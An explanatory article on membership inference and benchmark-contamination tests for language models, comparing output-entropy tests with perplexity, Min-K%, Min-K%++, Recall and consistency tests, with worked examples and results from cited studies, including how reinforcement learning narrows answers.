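# Output entropy as a test for memorised training data, compared with log-probability and consistency tests

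## What does a membership test ask, and how is it scored?

A membership test is a procedure for estimating whether a particular example, such as a news article or an exam question, was in the data on which a machine-learning model trained. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, gave the question its usual form: take one data record and the ability to query a model, and decide whether the record was in the training set. Records that were in it are members and all others are non-members. The research literature calls the procedure a membership inference attack, because it began as a way to measure privacy leaks. (One of Shokri's datasets held hospital discharge records, where mere inclusion is sensitive.)

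The question has two more uses with language models. Authors and publishers want evidence that a company trained on their work, and people who compare models want to know whether the test questions were in the training data, since a high score may then reflect exposure rather than skill. Anyone who holds the training data can search it. The developers of GPT-3, for example, looked for runs of thirteen words that their test sets shared with the training text, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024). Many developers publish no training data, however, so outsiders can only examine the model's behaviour. One possible sign that a model trained on a text is unusually low variation in its output, which entropy measures. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built tests on this sign in *Detecting Data Contamination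 from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the next-token distribution, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

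Suppose that after "The answer is" the model gives probability 0.7 to "12", 0.2 to "14" and 0.1 to "16". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give essentially the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three answers in ten will differ from "12". A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At T = 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

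The entropy of such a distribution measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Token-level entropy is the entropy at one step of the output, and an entropy sequence lists these values for every step of an answer.

### Membership, memorisation and contamination

A text is a member if it was in the model's training data. A model has memorised a training example if it can reproduce the example, or an answer that training fixed, more or less exactly. Suppose a competition maths problem appeared once in the training data, with its solution, and the finished model never produces the published solution in a thousand attempts. The problem is still a member, but there is no sign that the model memorised it. If the problem also belongs to a benchmark, the benchmark is contaminated. Ravaut and colleagues use that word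 for any leakage of evaluation data into training data, whether or not it raised the score. They separate input contamination, where only the question leaked, from input+label contamination, where the answer leaked too.

Language models often fail to reproduce texts they were trained on. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a compute-intensive membership test on a model of 140 million parameters. They compared its behaviour on each text with that of 128 reference models, which had trained on different random halves of the data. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of the easiest of these members to extract, the model would complete the text about once in 100,000 tries, so a tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have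 a 90% chance of success.

A model can also reproduce text that was not in its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before, and that writing "cat" a thousand times on request reveals nothing about its training data. In their experiments on carefully deduplicated text, models trained on a large enough dataset completed held-out passages almost exactly as often as training passages. At that size, all the apparent extraction came from generalisation.

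### Three stages of training

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. Large runs often make a single pass over the data, so the model may have seen a member only once. Each member's effect on the model also weakens as the data grows. Morris and colleagues estimate that models of the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They predict from a fitted curve that a simple loss-based test on the average example does no better than guessing once a model has trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, and they note that all contemporary language models are in that range.

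Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions by training it on pairs of prompts and responses. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, except that it sums only over the tokens of the response, given the prompt. A member at this stage is a prompt-response pair, and training raises the probability of that exact response to the prompt.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example responses to copy. The developer supplies a problem and a checker that verifies final answers. The model writes several answers, the checker gives each a reward (for example, 1 if correct and 0 otherwise), and the update makes the successful answers more probable. A member is a problem used in this training, and its reference answer enters training only through the checker. Tao and colleagues stress that RLVR changes the distribution of the model's responses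 rather than the likelihood of the prompt. When they compared their tests with older ones designed for pretraining, they therefore applied the older ones to the model's responses instead of the question.

### What the tester can observe

Tests differ in how much of the model they require. Ravaut and colleagues use the labels black-box for access to output text alone, gray-box for access to token probabilities as well, and white-box for access to the weights and everything computed from them. Tests that compare repeated answers need only text. Token-level entropy needs at least gray-box access. (Tao and colleagues call their setting black-box, by which they mean no internal states, gradients or training data, but their method does read token probabilities.)

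Calculating exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which commercial interfaces rarely provide. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, the interface returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Leaving out the rest matters little, because a few tokens usually have most of the probability. Tao and colleagues lost only a little accuracy when they computed entropy from the top three. The interface returns these values for tokens the model generates, not for text the tester supplies, so it works for tests on the model's own answers but not for tests that have to score a given document.

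Often an API does not return even the top few log-probabilities. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes OpenAI's error message for models in the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though the same user did get some values back from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a request at temperature 0.1 failed because the model accepted only the default of 1. That restriction rules out any test that requires choosing the sampling temperature. Entropy tests are therefore mostly useful to a model's developer, or to anyone working with a model whose weights are public. Outsiders cannot run them at all on many closed reasoning models.

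### Ranking members against non-members

A membership test gives each example a score, with higher meaning more likely to be a member. For an entropy test the score could be the average entropy with its sign reversed. To evaluate the test, researchers take examples whose status they know and look at how the scores fall. Here are two invented tests, each applied to three members and three non-members, with the examples in order from highest score to lowest:

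| Rank | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | member | member |
| 2 | non-member | member |
| 3 | member | non-member |
| 4 | member | non-member |
| 5 | non-member | member |
| 6 | non-member | non-member |

Three members and three non-members make nine pairs of one member and one non-member. In test A, the top member outranks all three non-members and the other two members each outrank two, so the test orders 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 pairs correctly. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the share of pairs ordered correctly, here 7/9, or 0.78. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

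On models of various sizes that had made one pass over a normal amount of data, the compute-heavy test by Hayes and colleagues had AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699. Repeating the data raised the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model, from 0.620 after one pass to 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, ran 5,760 experiments on pretraining data for each of a set of less compute-heavy tests, and most AUCs fell between 0.50 and 0.52. Reading any of these AUCs as a measure of membership detection assumes that members and non-members are otherwise alike, since a test can also score well by picking up a difference in date or topic.

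### Accusing someone

Test B also orders seven of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.78. But suppose an auditor wants to name examples that a developer trained on, without making a single false accusation. The auditor has to stop after naming one of the three members with test A, but can name two with test B.

The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate shows this difference. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that score above a chosen threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of members that do. For a 5% false positive rate, a researcher sets the threshold so that at most 5% of non-members score above it, then calculates the share of members above it. Random guessing would find 5% of members.

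Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for this measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using an image classifier as an example. A simple test that treats low loss as a sign of membership was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but its accuracy came from recognising non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members at all, and among the 1% of images it ranked most likely to be members it was right only 48% of the time. AUC can mislead in the same way, because more than half of it typically comes from thresholds that would wrongly flag over half of the non-members. A test can also do much better at low false positive rates than its AUC suggests. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a test on a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model that beat its strongest rival by only 4.7% in AUC (0.862), yet found roughly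 five to ten times as many members as the second-best methods at a false positive rate near 0.1%.

The reliability of an accusation also depends on how rare members are. Rezaei and Liu (2020) observe in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that most candidates in reality are non-members. If 20 questions in a benchmark of 1,000 leaked into training, a test that finds 40% of members at a 5% false positive rate would flag 8 leaked questions and 49 clean ones, so about six in seven accusations would be wrong. If the test found the same 8 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only about one clean question. A 5% false positive rate is therefore lenient, and Carlini and colleagues consider rates between 3% and 40% too high to be practically meaningful.

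Small benchmarks have too few non-members to test even the lenient standard. Tao and colleagues put half of the problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition with thirty problems a year, into a model's training data. That leaves fifteen non-members, so a single false alarm is a rate of 6.7%. Their main results therefore give AUC and the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are members with the share of members that the test flags. F1 can mislead, because flagging every example in an evenly split set scores 0.67. In their results, perplexity, an older test, also scores 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles, but its AUC there is 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

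In real use, the tester also has to choose the threshold without knowing which texts were in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that the best threshold varies with model size and the type of text, so a value tuned on one model may give a quite different false positive rate on another.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, go further and argue that no accuser can establish the false positive rate for a commercial model. The relevant rate is how often a model that had not trained on the disputed text would still score this high on it, and false alarms on other texts do not measure that. In their example, a model that never trained on the disputed text has low loss on it half the time, by chance in training, and high loss on every other unseen text. The false positive rate measured on those other texts is zero, while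 the true rate is 50%. Outsiders could discover this only by retraining the model many times without the text, which they cannot do.

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof, including one that a publisher can prepare in advance. The publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before posting it, and later checks where the model ranks that number among the billion possible ones. If the number is among the thousand most probable, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million, and the test requires no retraining. This method doesn't work for text already in circulation, which includes most benchmark questions.

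## Why would training on an example lower the entropy of a model's outputs?

If nobody has planted a number in the training data, a tester has to look for traces that training leaves in the model's behaviour. Low entropy is one possible trace. Training makes particular outputs more probable, and because probabilities sum to one, the alternatives become less probable. If training keeps favouring the same outputs, the model ends up answering the question in nearly the same way every time. This reasoning holds better for some kinds of training than for others.

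### Entropy at one token

Suppose a model is about to write the next token of an answer and gives each token v in its vocabulary the probability p(v). The token-level entropy at that step is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If only four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.030 = 0.030 and each unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046. The total is 0.168 nats, most of it from three tokens that share 3% of the probability. If all four tokens have probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4 = 1.386 nats, the most that four options allow.

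Entropy depends only on the model's predicted distribution, while log-probability also depends on which token actually comes next. Suppose a model is predicting the next token of a newspaper article, and it gives one token probability 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. If the article continues with the likely token, the log-probability is log 0.97 = −0.03. If it continues with one of the other three, the log-probability is log 0.01 = −4.6. The entropy is 0.168 in both cases, because it measures how concentrated the prediction is, regardless of whether it is correct.

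Training on a text does not always lower entropy. Pretraining is designed to raise a text's log-probability, and this also lowers the entropy at a step if the text's actual token was already the most likely one. But suppose the most likely token has probability 0.97, and the actual token and two others have 0.01 each. If training raises the actual token to 0.40 and lowers the most likely one to 0.58, the log-probability rises from −4.6 to −0.9, but the entropy also rises, from 0.168 to 0.775 nats. Entropy starts to fall only once the actual token has become the most likely. This may never happen for a text that the model saw once in pretraining, so low entropy is a more plausible sign of training that reinforced the same outputs many times.

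### Three measurements of one distribution

Log-probability and entropy become much more alike when the tester scores tokens that the model generated itself. Consistency tests use a related measure, the agreement between repeated answers.

Entropy is the average negative log-probability of tokens drawn at random from the distribution. Token v is drawn with probability p(v) and has negative log-probability −log p(v), so the average is Σ p(v) × (−log p(v)). In the example, 97% of draws have a negative log-probability of 0.030 and 3% have one of 4.605, which gives an entropy of 0.168.

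Now draw twice. Both draws give v with probability p(v)², so the chance that they agree is Σ p(v)², or 0.941 in the example. The negative logarithm of that chance is 0.061. It is known as the Rényi entropy of order 2, one of a family of measures with the formula

H_α = log(Σ p(v)^α) / (1 − α).

The order α controls how much the most probable tokens count. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary (Shannon) entropy. As α goes to infinity, only the most probable token matters, and the result is its negative log-probability. Greedy decoding always picks that token, so the negative log-probability of a greedy token is the Rényi entropy of order infinity, which is 0.030 here.

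| What the tester measures | Equivalent entropy | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Four equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-probability of a sampled token | Shannon (order 1) | 0.168 | 1.386 |
| Chance that two samples agree, as a negative logarithm | Rényi, order 2 | 0.061 | 1.386 |
| Negative log-probability of the greedy token | Rényi, order infinity | 0.030 | 1.386 |

When a test scores a given text, log-probability measures how well the model predicted that text, which entropy does not. If the test instead scores the model's own answer, there is no outside text to predict, and log-probability becomes another estimate of how concentrated the distribution is. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that, on greedy output, its order-infinity test is the same as Min-K%, a log-probability test that looks at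 the least probable tokens of a text.

This affects how to read the comparison by Tao and colleagues, who applied the older log-probability tests to the model's own responses. The average negative log-probability, whose exponential is perplexity, is then a noisy estimate of average entropy if the response was sampled, and the order-infinity version of average entropy if the response was greedy. An entropy test can still do better because it uses the whole distribution at each step instead of one draw, so it also depends on how the model spreads the leftover probability. (If a single token had the remaining 3% in the example, the entropy would be 0.135 instead of 0.168, but the greedy token's log-probability would be the same.) An entropy test may also combine the values along an answer differently, or disturb the model first. Both kinds of test still use the same underlying signal, so if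 entropy has a large advantage on the model's own answers, one of these differences must explain it.

### From one token to a whole answer

Small uncertainties at each token add up over an answer. If each of 100 tokens had the 0.97 distribution regardless of what came before, the greedy answer would have a probability of 4.8%, and two sampled answers would match exactly about once in 430 tries. The whole-answer entropy would be 100 × 0.168 = 16.8 nats. In general, whole-answer entropy is the sum of the token-level entropies along an answer, averaged over answers sampled from the model.

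Entropies computed along a single greedy answer capture only part of this. If the model would have solved the problem quite differently after another first word, the only sign of that in the greedy answer's entropies is a higher value at the first word.

Token entropy can also be high for reasons unrelated to the variety of solutions. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) calls it "locally blind" because a model can keep its average token entropy up by varying plausible-looking tokens that lead to invalid reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training technique in which a model learns from its own outputs, describes a model that had higher token entropy than one trained by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but gave less diverse answers. Entropy over whole answers may be high just because the model gives many different wrong answers, since there are far more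 wrong answers than right ones.

### Entropy in earlier membership tests

Researchers first used entropy to find the training data of classifiers, which output one distribution over a fixed set of labels. Shokri and colleagues plotted the entropy of these outputs in their original work and found that it differed markedly between training and test records. An attacker can therefore classify a record as part of the training data if the entropy of the model's prediction is below some threshold.

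That attack has the blind spot described above, since it ignores the correct label. A classifier that gives 97% to the wrong label has the same entropy as one that gives 97% to the right label, but training pushes members towards the right one. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, repaired this with a modified entropy. For a record whose correct label is y, it is

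−(1 − p(y)) log p(y) − Σ p(j) log(1 − p(j)),

where the sum runs over the wrong labels j. The measure falls as the correct label gains probability and rises as any wrong label does. With the four probabilities from the example, it is 0.001 if the correct label has 0.97 and 7.96 if the correct label has 0.01. Plain entropy gives 0.168 for both.

Song and Mittal found that the modified version consistently beat plain entropy, especially with a separate threshold for each label. They also ran a set of these simple tests on models with two published defences against membership inference. The defences' developers had reported attack accuracies of 50% to 52%, close to guessing, but the simple tests reached 59% to 74%.

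A language model is a classifier with one label per token in its vocabulary, so both kinds of entropy apply to it. Li and colleagues used them on models that take images as well as text. For an image, the tester has no "correct token" to score, so only the unmodified entropy can be used. The researchers asked the model to describe the image, fed the image and description back in, and averaged the Rényi entropy over the K% of positions where it was highest. They took a low average as a sign that the image was in the training data.

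Their results fit the equivalence for self-generated text reasonably well. On photos from Flickr, with the model LLaVA 1.5, average Shannon entropy over the generated description had an AUC of 0.702, against 0.667 for perplexity. The non-members were newer than the members, which could help any test tell them apart. On a harder set, where the non-members were synthetic images made from the members' captions, both measures had an AUC of 0.564.

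The results differed for given texts. For 64-word answers from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, perplexity had an AUC of 0.988 and modified entropy 0.993, but plain entropy reached only 0.750. GPT-4 wrote the non-member answers, so these scores may partly reflect its style. For the longest passages from the underlying language model's pretraining data, plain entropy did better than perplexity, with an AUC of 0.621 against 0.582. Li and colleagues suggest that tests relying on the exact next token work best soon after the model trained on the text, and that the shape of the whole distribution survives later training better. This hypothesis rests on a few comparisons, but it would favour entropy for models trained in many stages.

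Entropy can also be used to choose which tokens to score by log-probability, as Zhang and Wu (2024) do in *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*. Their test selects a text's "surprising" tokens, where the entropy of the model's distribution is below a cutoff and the actual token's log-probability is among the lowest in the text. It then averages the log-probabilities of those tokens. Texts in the training data should have a higher average, because training on a text makes its surprising tokens slightly more probable.

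The entropy cutoff removes tokens that carry little information. If a model divides its probability evenly among 100 candidate names, the actual name has a log-probability of −4.6, the same as the 0.01 token in the four-option example. Any model that has not learned the name will give it a low value, whether or not the text was in its training data. In the four-option case the model strongly favoured a different token, so even a small gain from training is easier to see. Zhang and Wu report improvements of up to 29.5% over earlier tests. Their test uses low entropy to select which tokens to examine, and training on the text gives the surprising tokens higher probability rather than lower entropy.

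Evidence from audio is less encouraging for tests on the model's own output. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had two models generate greedy answers about recordings, then used a simple classifier to combine perplexity, Shannon entropy, Rényi measures and several other measures of each answer into one score. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, this combined test had an AUC of 0.938 for one model. But a classifier that used only acoustic features of the recordings reached 0.998, because the training and test recordings sounded different. On the two datasets where the acoustic classifier did no better than chance, the combined test had AUCs from 0.489 to 0.524, so whatever the models had retained of individual training recordings barely showed in the entropy of their answers.

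### The entropy of the training text

Some studies of memorisation use "entropy" to mean a property of the data. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, calculate it from how often each token occurs in the training text, without using model probabilities. A passage that repeats a few tokens therefore has lower entropy than one with a varied vocabulary.

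In one experiment, researchers gave a model the first 100 tokens of passages from its training data. They scored each continuation by its edit distance from the real next 50 tokens, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to make the two match. For single passages, the correlation between text entropy and edit distance was only about 0.6, partly because 50 tokens can't have an entropy above log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, however varied the source is. When the researchers pooled all passages with the same edit distance and computed one entropy per pool, the correlation rose to 0.945 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.972 for OLMo-1B, two models with public training data. On the fitted line for OLMo-2-7B, the entropy was about 3.7 bits for exactly reproduced passages and 10.8 bits for those the model got entirely wrong.

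So a model reproduces low-entropy text more readily. The correlation includes only members, so it concerns which members a model memorises. This complicates the use of output entropy as a membership test, because a model that never trained on a repetitive text can also predict it easily. A table of contents or a licence notice may get low output entropy for that reason alone.

### How reinforcement learning narrows answers

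Reinforcement learning gives the strongest reason to expect low output entropy on training examples, because it repeatedly trains a model on its own answers. This can narrow the answers to a few similar ones, an effect called policy collapse (a model's policy is its rule for choosing outputs).

A simplified case shows the mechanism. A model has three ways to start a problem. It uses method A 60% of the time and methods B and C 20% each. A and B always lead to the correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and C never does. The average reward is therefore 0.8. A basic update raises or lowers each method's score by the method's probability times the gap between its reward and the average, and the model converts the scores back into probabilities. The changes are:

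- A: 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.12
- B: 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04
- C: 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16

A and B are equally good, but A gains three times as much because the model samples it three times as often. After one such update with a step size of 5, the probabilities are about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, and the entropy over methods drops from 0.95 to 0.68 nats. A was three times as likely as B and is now four and a half times as likely. Real training estimates these changes from a few sampled answers, so a correct method that the model doesn't sample gets no credit.

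Training also makes a model's wording less varied. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) explains that GRPO compares several answers to one problem and then assigns the same credit to every token of an answer, so incidental phrases in a successful answer become more probable along with the reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which lower entropy reduces exploration, and the favoured answers are then rewarded again. In one run with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

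In this literature, "collapse" can also mean a failure that is accompanied by rising entropy. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) uses the word for a sudden drop in reward to below half its earlier value within 50 steps, lasting at least ten steps. In the runs it examines, entropy rose sharply as the drop began. A model from such a run would have high entropy even on the problems it trained on.

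For a membership test, how much more entropy falls on training problems than on other problems matters more than the overall decline. The updates reward answers to the training problems, and answers to other problems change only because the same parameters produce them. Outputs should therefore narrow on both, but more on the training problems.

### Seen and unseen prompts

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured both effects. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, a seven-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant designed to encourage exploration. At intervals they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. Under both algorithms, the answers became less varied in wording, logic and meaning.

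To see what was becoming fixed, they looked for rigid phrases, meaning sequences of three tokens that occur in at least half of the answers to a prompt. GPT-4o sorted these into restatements of the problem, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem", and symbolic steps such as an equation. The symbolic ones increased fastest. Zhang and colleagues then compared their number on prompts from the training set and on unseen prompts:

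| Training step | Seen prompts | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

At step 50, seen and unseen prompts had almost the same number of rigid phrases. By step 200, seen prompts had about a third more. But the count for unseen prompts had quadrupled by then, and was well above the count for seen prompts at step 100. A tester who doesn't know how many steps the model was trained for could not tell from the count alone whether a prompt had been seen.

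They also grouped the answers to each prompt by their symbolic phrases, with each group representing one way of structuring the solution. At most two structures covered all the answers for 22 of 49 seen prompts (44.9%) and 11 of 49 unseen ones (22.5%). With a limit of four structures, the shares were 67.3% and 55.1%. The sample is small, but at these rates, a tester who flagged every prompt with at most two structures would find 45% of the seen prompts at a false positive rate of 22%, which is far too high to support an accusation. The difference between the groups is still useful, and the researchers based a consistency test on it, Min-kNN Distance, which compares the most similar of the repeated answers.

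Tao and colleagues had the same difficulty with entropy. In their models, many tokens had near-zero entropy whether or not the problem had been in the reinforcement-learning data. They concluded that raw entropy was an unreliable sign of contamination and that the tester has to disturb the model first, for instance by asking for a different solution. Their perplexity results agree with this, since perplexity on the model's own responses is very close to average entropy. The AUC for perplexity averaged 0.51 on one of their two main models and 0.53 on the other.

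Entropy also depends on whether the model gets the answer right. Across six training objectives and two model sizes, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that token entropy stayed higher in failed answers than in successful ones. An easy example outside the training data that the model solves every time may therefore have lower entropy than a training example it still gets wrong. The paper also estimates that the range of correct solutions shrank in every trained model for which it could report a figure.

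### Where in an answer the narrowing occurs

The average entropy of an answer could also miss the narrowing because it happens in a few places. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found where it happens using the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5). A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model had stopped finding.

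At steps 50 and 275 of its training, a three-billion-parameter model gave 320 answers to each of 150 problems that were not in its training data. Between those steps, the chance that a single answer was correct rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of valid solutions that appeared among the 320 answers fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The share also fell, from 56.4% to 28.6%, on 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, so the drop was not only due to the model failing harder problems.

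Next they compared the probabilities that an earlier and a later version of the model gave to each token in valid solutions. The average log-probability dropped by 4.50 nats per token for tokens before the first arithmetic operator, and by 0.28 for tokens after it. In a second model, trained with GRPO, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71, and the entropy over openings (the first number and operator of a valid solution) fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats.

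The first model could still reach the lost solutions. When Zhou and Li started its answer with a few words such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate at which it completed a valid solution with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Asking it to use a different valid method raised the share of solutions found only from 11.1% to 12.5%, a change that could be chance. So a model may fail to switch methods on request even for problems it never trained on, which weakens any test that treats this failure as a sign that a problem was in the training data.

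Because nobody can list all the solutions to an ordinary mathematics problem, they measured the entropy of the first calculation in each answer. Across six benchmarks, this entropy was 30% lower after reinforcement learning in a seven-billion-parameter model and 41% lower in a fourteen-billion-parameter one. On a problem asking how many cookies someone baked last year, the original model worked backwards from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After reinforcement learning, it did so in none of 64 answers and set up the same equation in 53 of them.

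If most of the drop in entropy is at the opening of an answer, averaging over the whole answer dilutes it. For example, a drop of 0.8 nats on one token of a 400-token answer lowers the average token entropy by 0.002 nats, which ordinary differences between problems would easily hide. A test that keeps the sequence of token entropies, or gives the opening extra weight, is more likely to detect the drop. According to Zhou and Li, some of the narrowing on long problems also comes later, because an answer can go wrong at more steps after the opening.

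The amount of narrowing also depends on the training recipe. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on worked Countdown solutions, and the share of valid solutions it found on unseen problems rose from 47.1% with one example solution per problem to 76.6% with eight. The OLMo-3 models went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on human-style preferences, then RLVR. The entropy of their first calculation fell from 1.189 nats after supervised fine-tuning to 1.137 after RLVR, while accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3%. If such a model's outputs stay as varied on the problems it trained on, an entropy test would have very little to detect.

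## How do log-probability tests work, and why do they weaken after reinforcement learning?

Log-probability tests are the usual way to look for pretraining data. The tester runs a text through the model, records the probability the model gives each token, and combines these probabilities into one score. Pretraining raises these probabilities, so a text from the training data should score higher than a similar text the model never trained on. Tao and colleagues compared their entropy tests with four tests of this kind: perplexity, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and Recall.

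### Perplexity and Min-K%

For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

The part in brackets is the average loss, so ranking texts by perplexity is the same as ranking them by loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity counts as a sign that the text was in the training data.

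Suppose a newspaper archive contains the sentence "The museum reopened in April 1998", and each word is one token. Here are invented probabilities from a model before and after it trained on the sentence:

| Token | Probability before | Log-probability before | Probability after | Log-probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| museum | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
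| reopened | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| in | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| April | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| 1998 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

The average log-probability is −2.72 before training and −2.19 after it, so perplexity falls from 15.2 to 8.9. But a tester has only the finished model, and a perplexity of 8.9 could also come from a more predictable sentence that the model never trained on.

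In this example, only two tokens changed, and both had very low probabilities to begin with. Min-K% concentrates on such tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probability, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their test picks the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

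Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the E selected tokens. They tried values of k from 10 to 50 on a separate set of texts and settled on 20.

With k = 20, only one token would be selected from a six-token sentence, so this example uses a third of the tokens instead. Before training, the two least likely tokens are "museum" and "reopened", and the score is (−4.61 − 3.91)/2 = −4.26. After training, they are "1998" and "museum", and the score is −3.11. The score rises by 1.15, while the average over all six tokens rises by 0.54. Leaving out easy tokens such as "in" makes the effect of training easier to see.

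Shi and colleagues evaluated the test on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards (non-members) and 394 older pages (members). Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, against 0.67 for perplexity. They also applied it to GPT-3 and 100 copyrighted books, and it flagged more than half of the sampled excerpts in nearly 90% of the books. The 90% figure depends on a threshold they set using books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and new books from 2023, which are easier to tell apart than a typical member and a similar non-member.

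According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words as training data, because such texts contain few improbable tokens whether or not the model trained on them.

### Min-K%++

A token's probability is easier to interpret alongside the probabilities of its alternatives. *Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.2 in a vocabulary of ten, which could be the most likely token or much less likely than another. Perplexity and Min-K% treat the two cases identically, but the token is more plausibly a sign of training in the first case.

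Min-K%++ therefore standardises each log-probability:

(log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p(v) when v is a token drawn from the model's own distribution at that step. (By the identity in the previous section, μ is the entropy with its sign reversed.) The test then averages the lowest k% of the standardised values.

If a token has probability 0.2 and the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, then μ = −2.26 and σ = 0.32, so the token's log-probability of −1.61 gives a score of 2.0. If instead one of the other nine has probability 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, then μ = −0.93 and σ = 1.20, and the score is −0.57.

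In theory, the method works because maximum-likelihood training tends to turn training examples into local peaks of the model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues derive this for continuous data, where a small step away from an example is well defined, and extend it to tokens by analogy. Their experiments on WikiMIA supported the formula. For one 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, raw log-probabilities had an AUC of 0.680, subtracting the mean raised it to 0.773, and also dividing by the standard deviation raised it to 0.848. A drawback is that the test needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

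### Recall

Recall compares the model's predictions for a text with and without something unrelated in front of it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, take a non-member prefix P, made of one or more passages known not to be in the training data, and calculate

Recall(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x),

where LL is the average log-probability of the text's tokens. Both values are negative, so the ratio is above 1 when the prefix makes the text harder to predict. If a text has an average log-probability of −2.0 alone and −2.4 after the prefix, it scores 1.2. One that goes from −2.5 to −2.6 scores 1.04, and the test ranks it as less likely to be a member.

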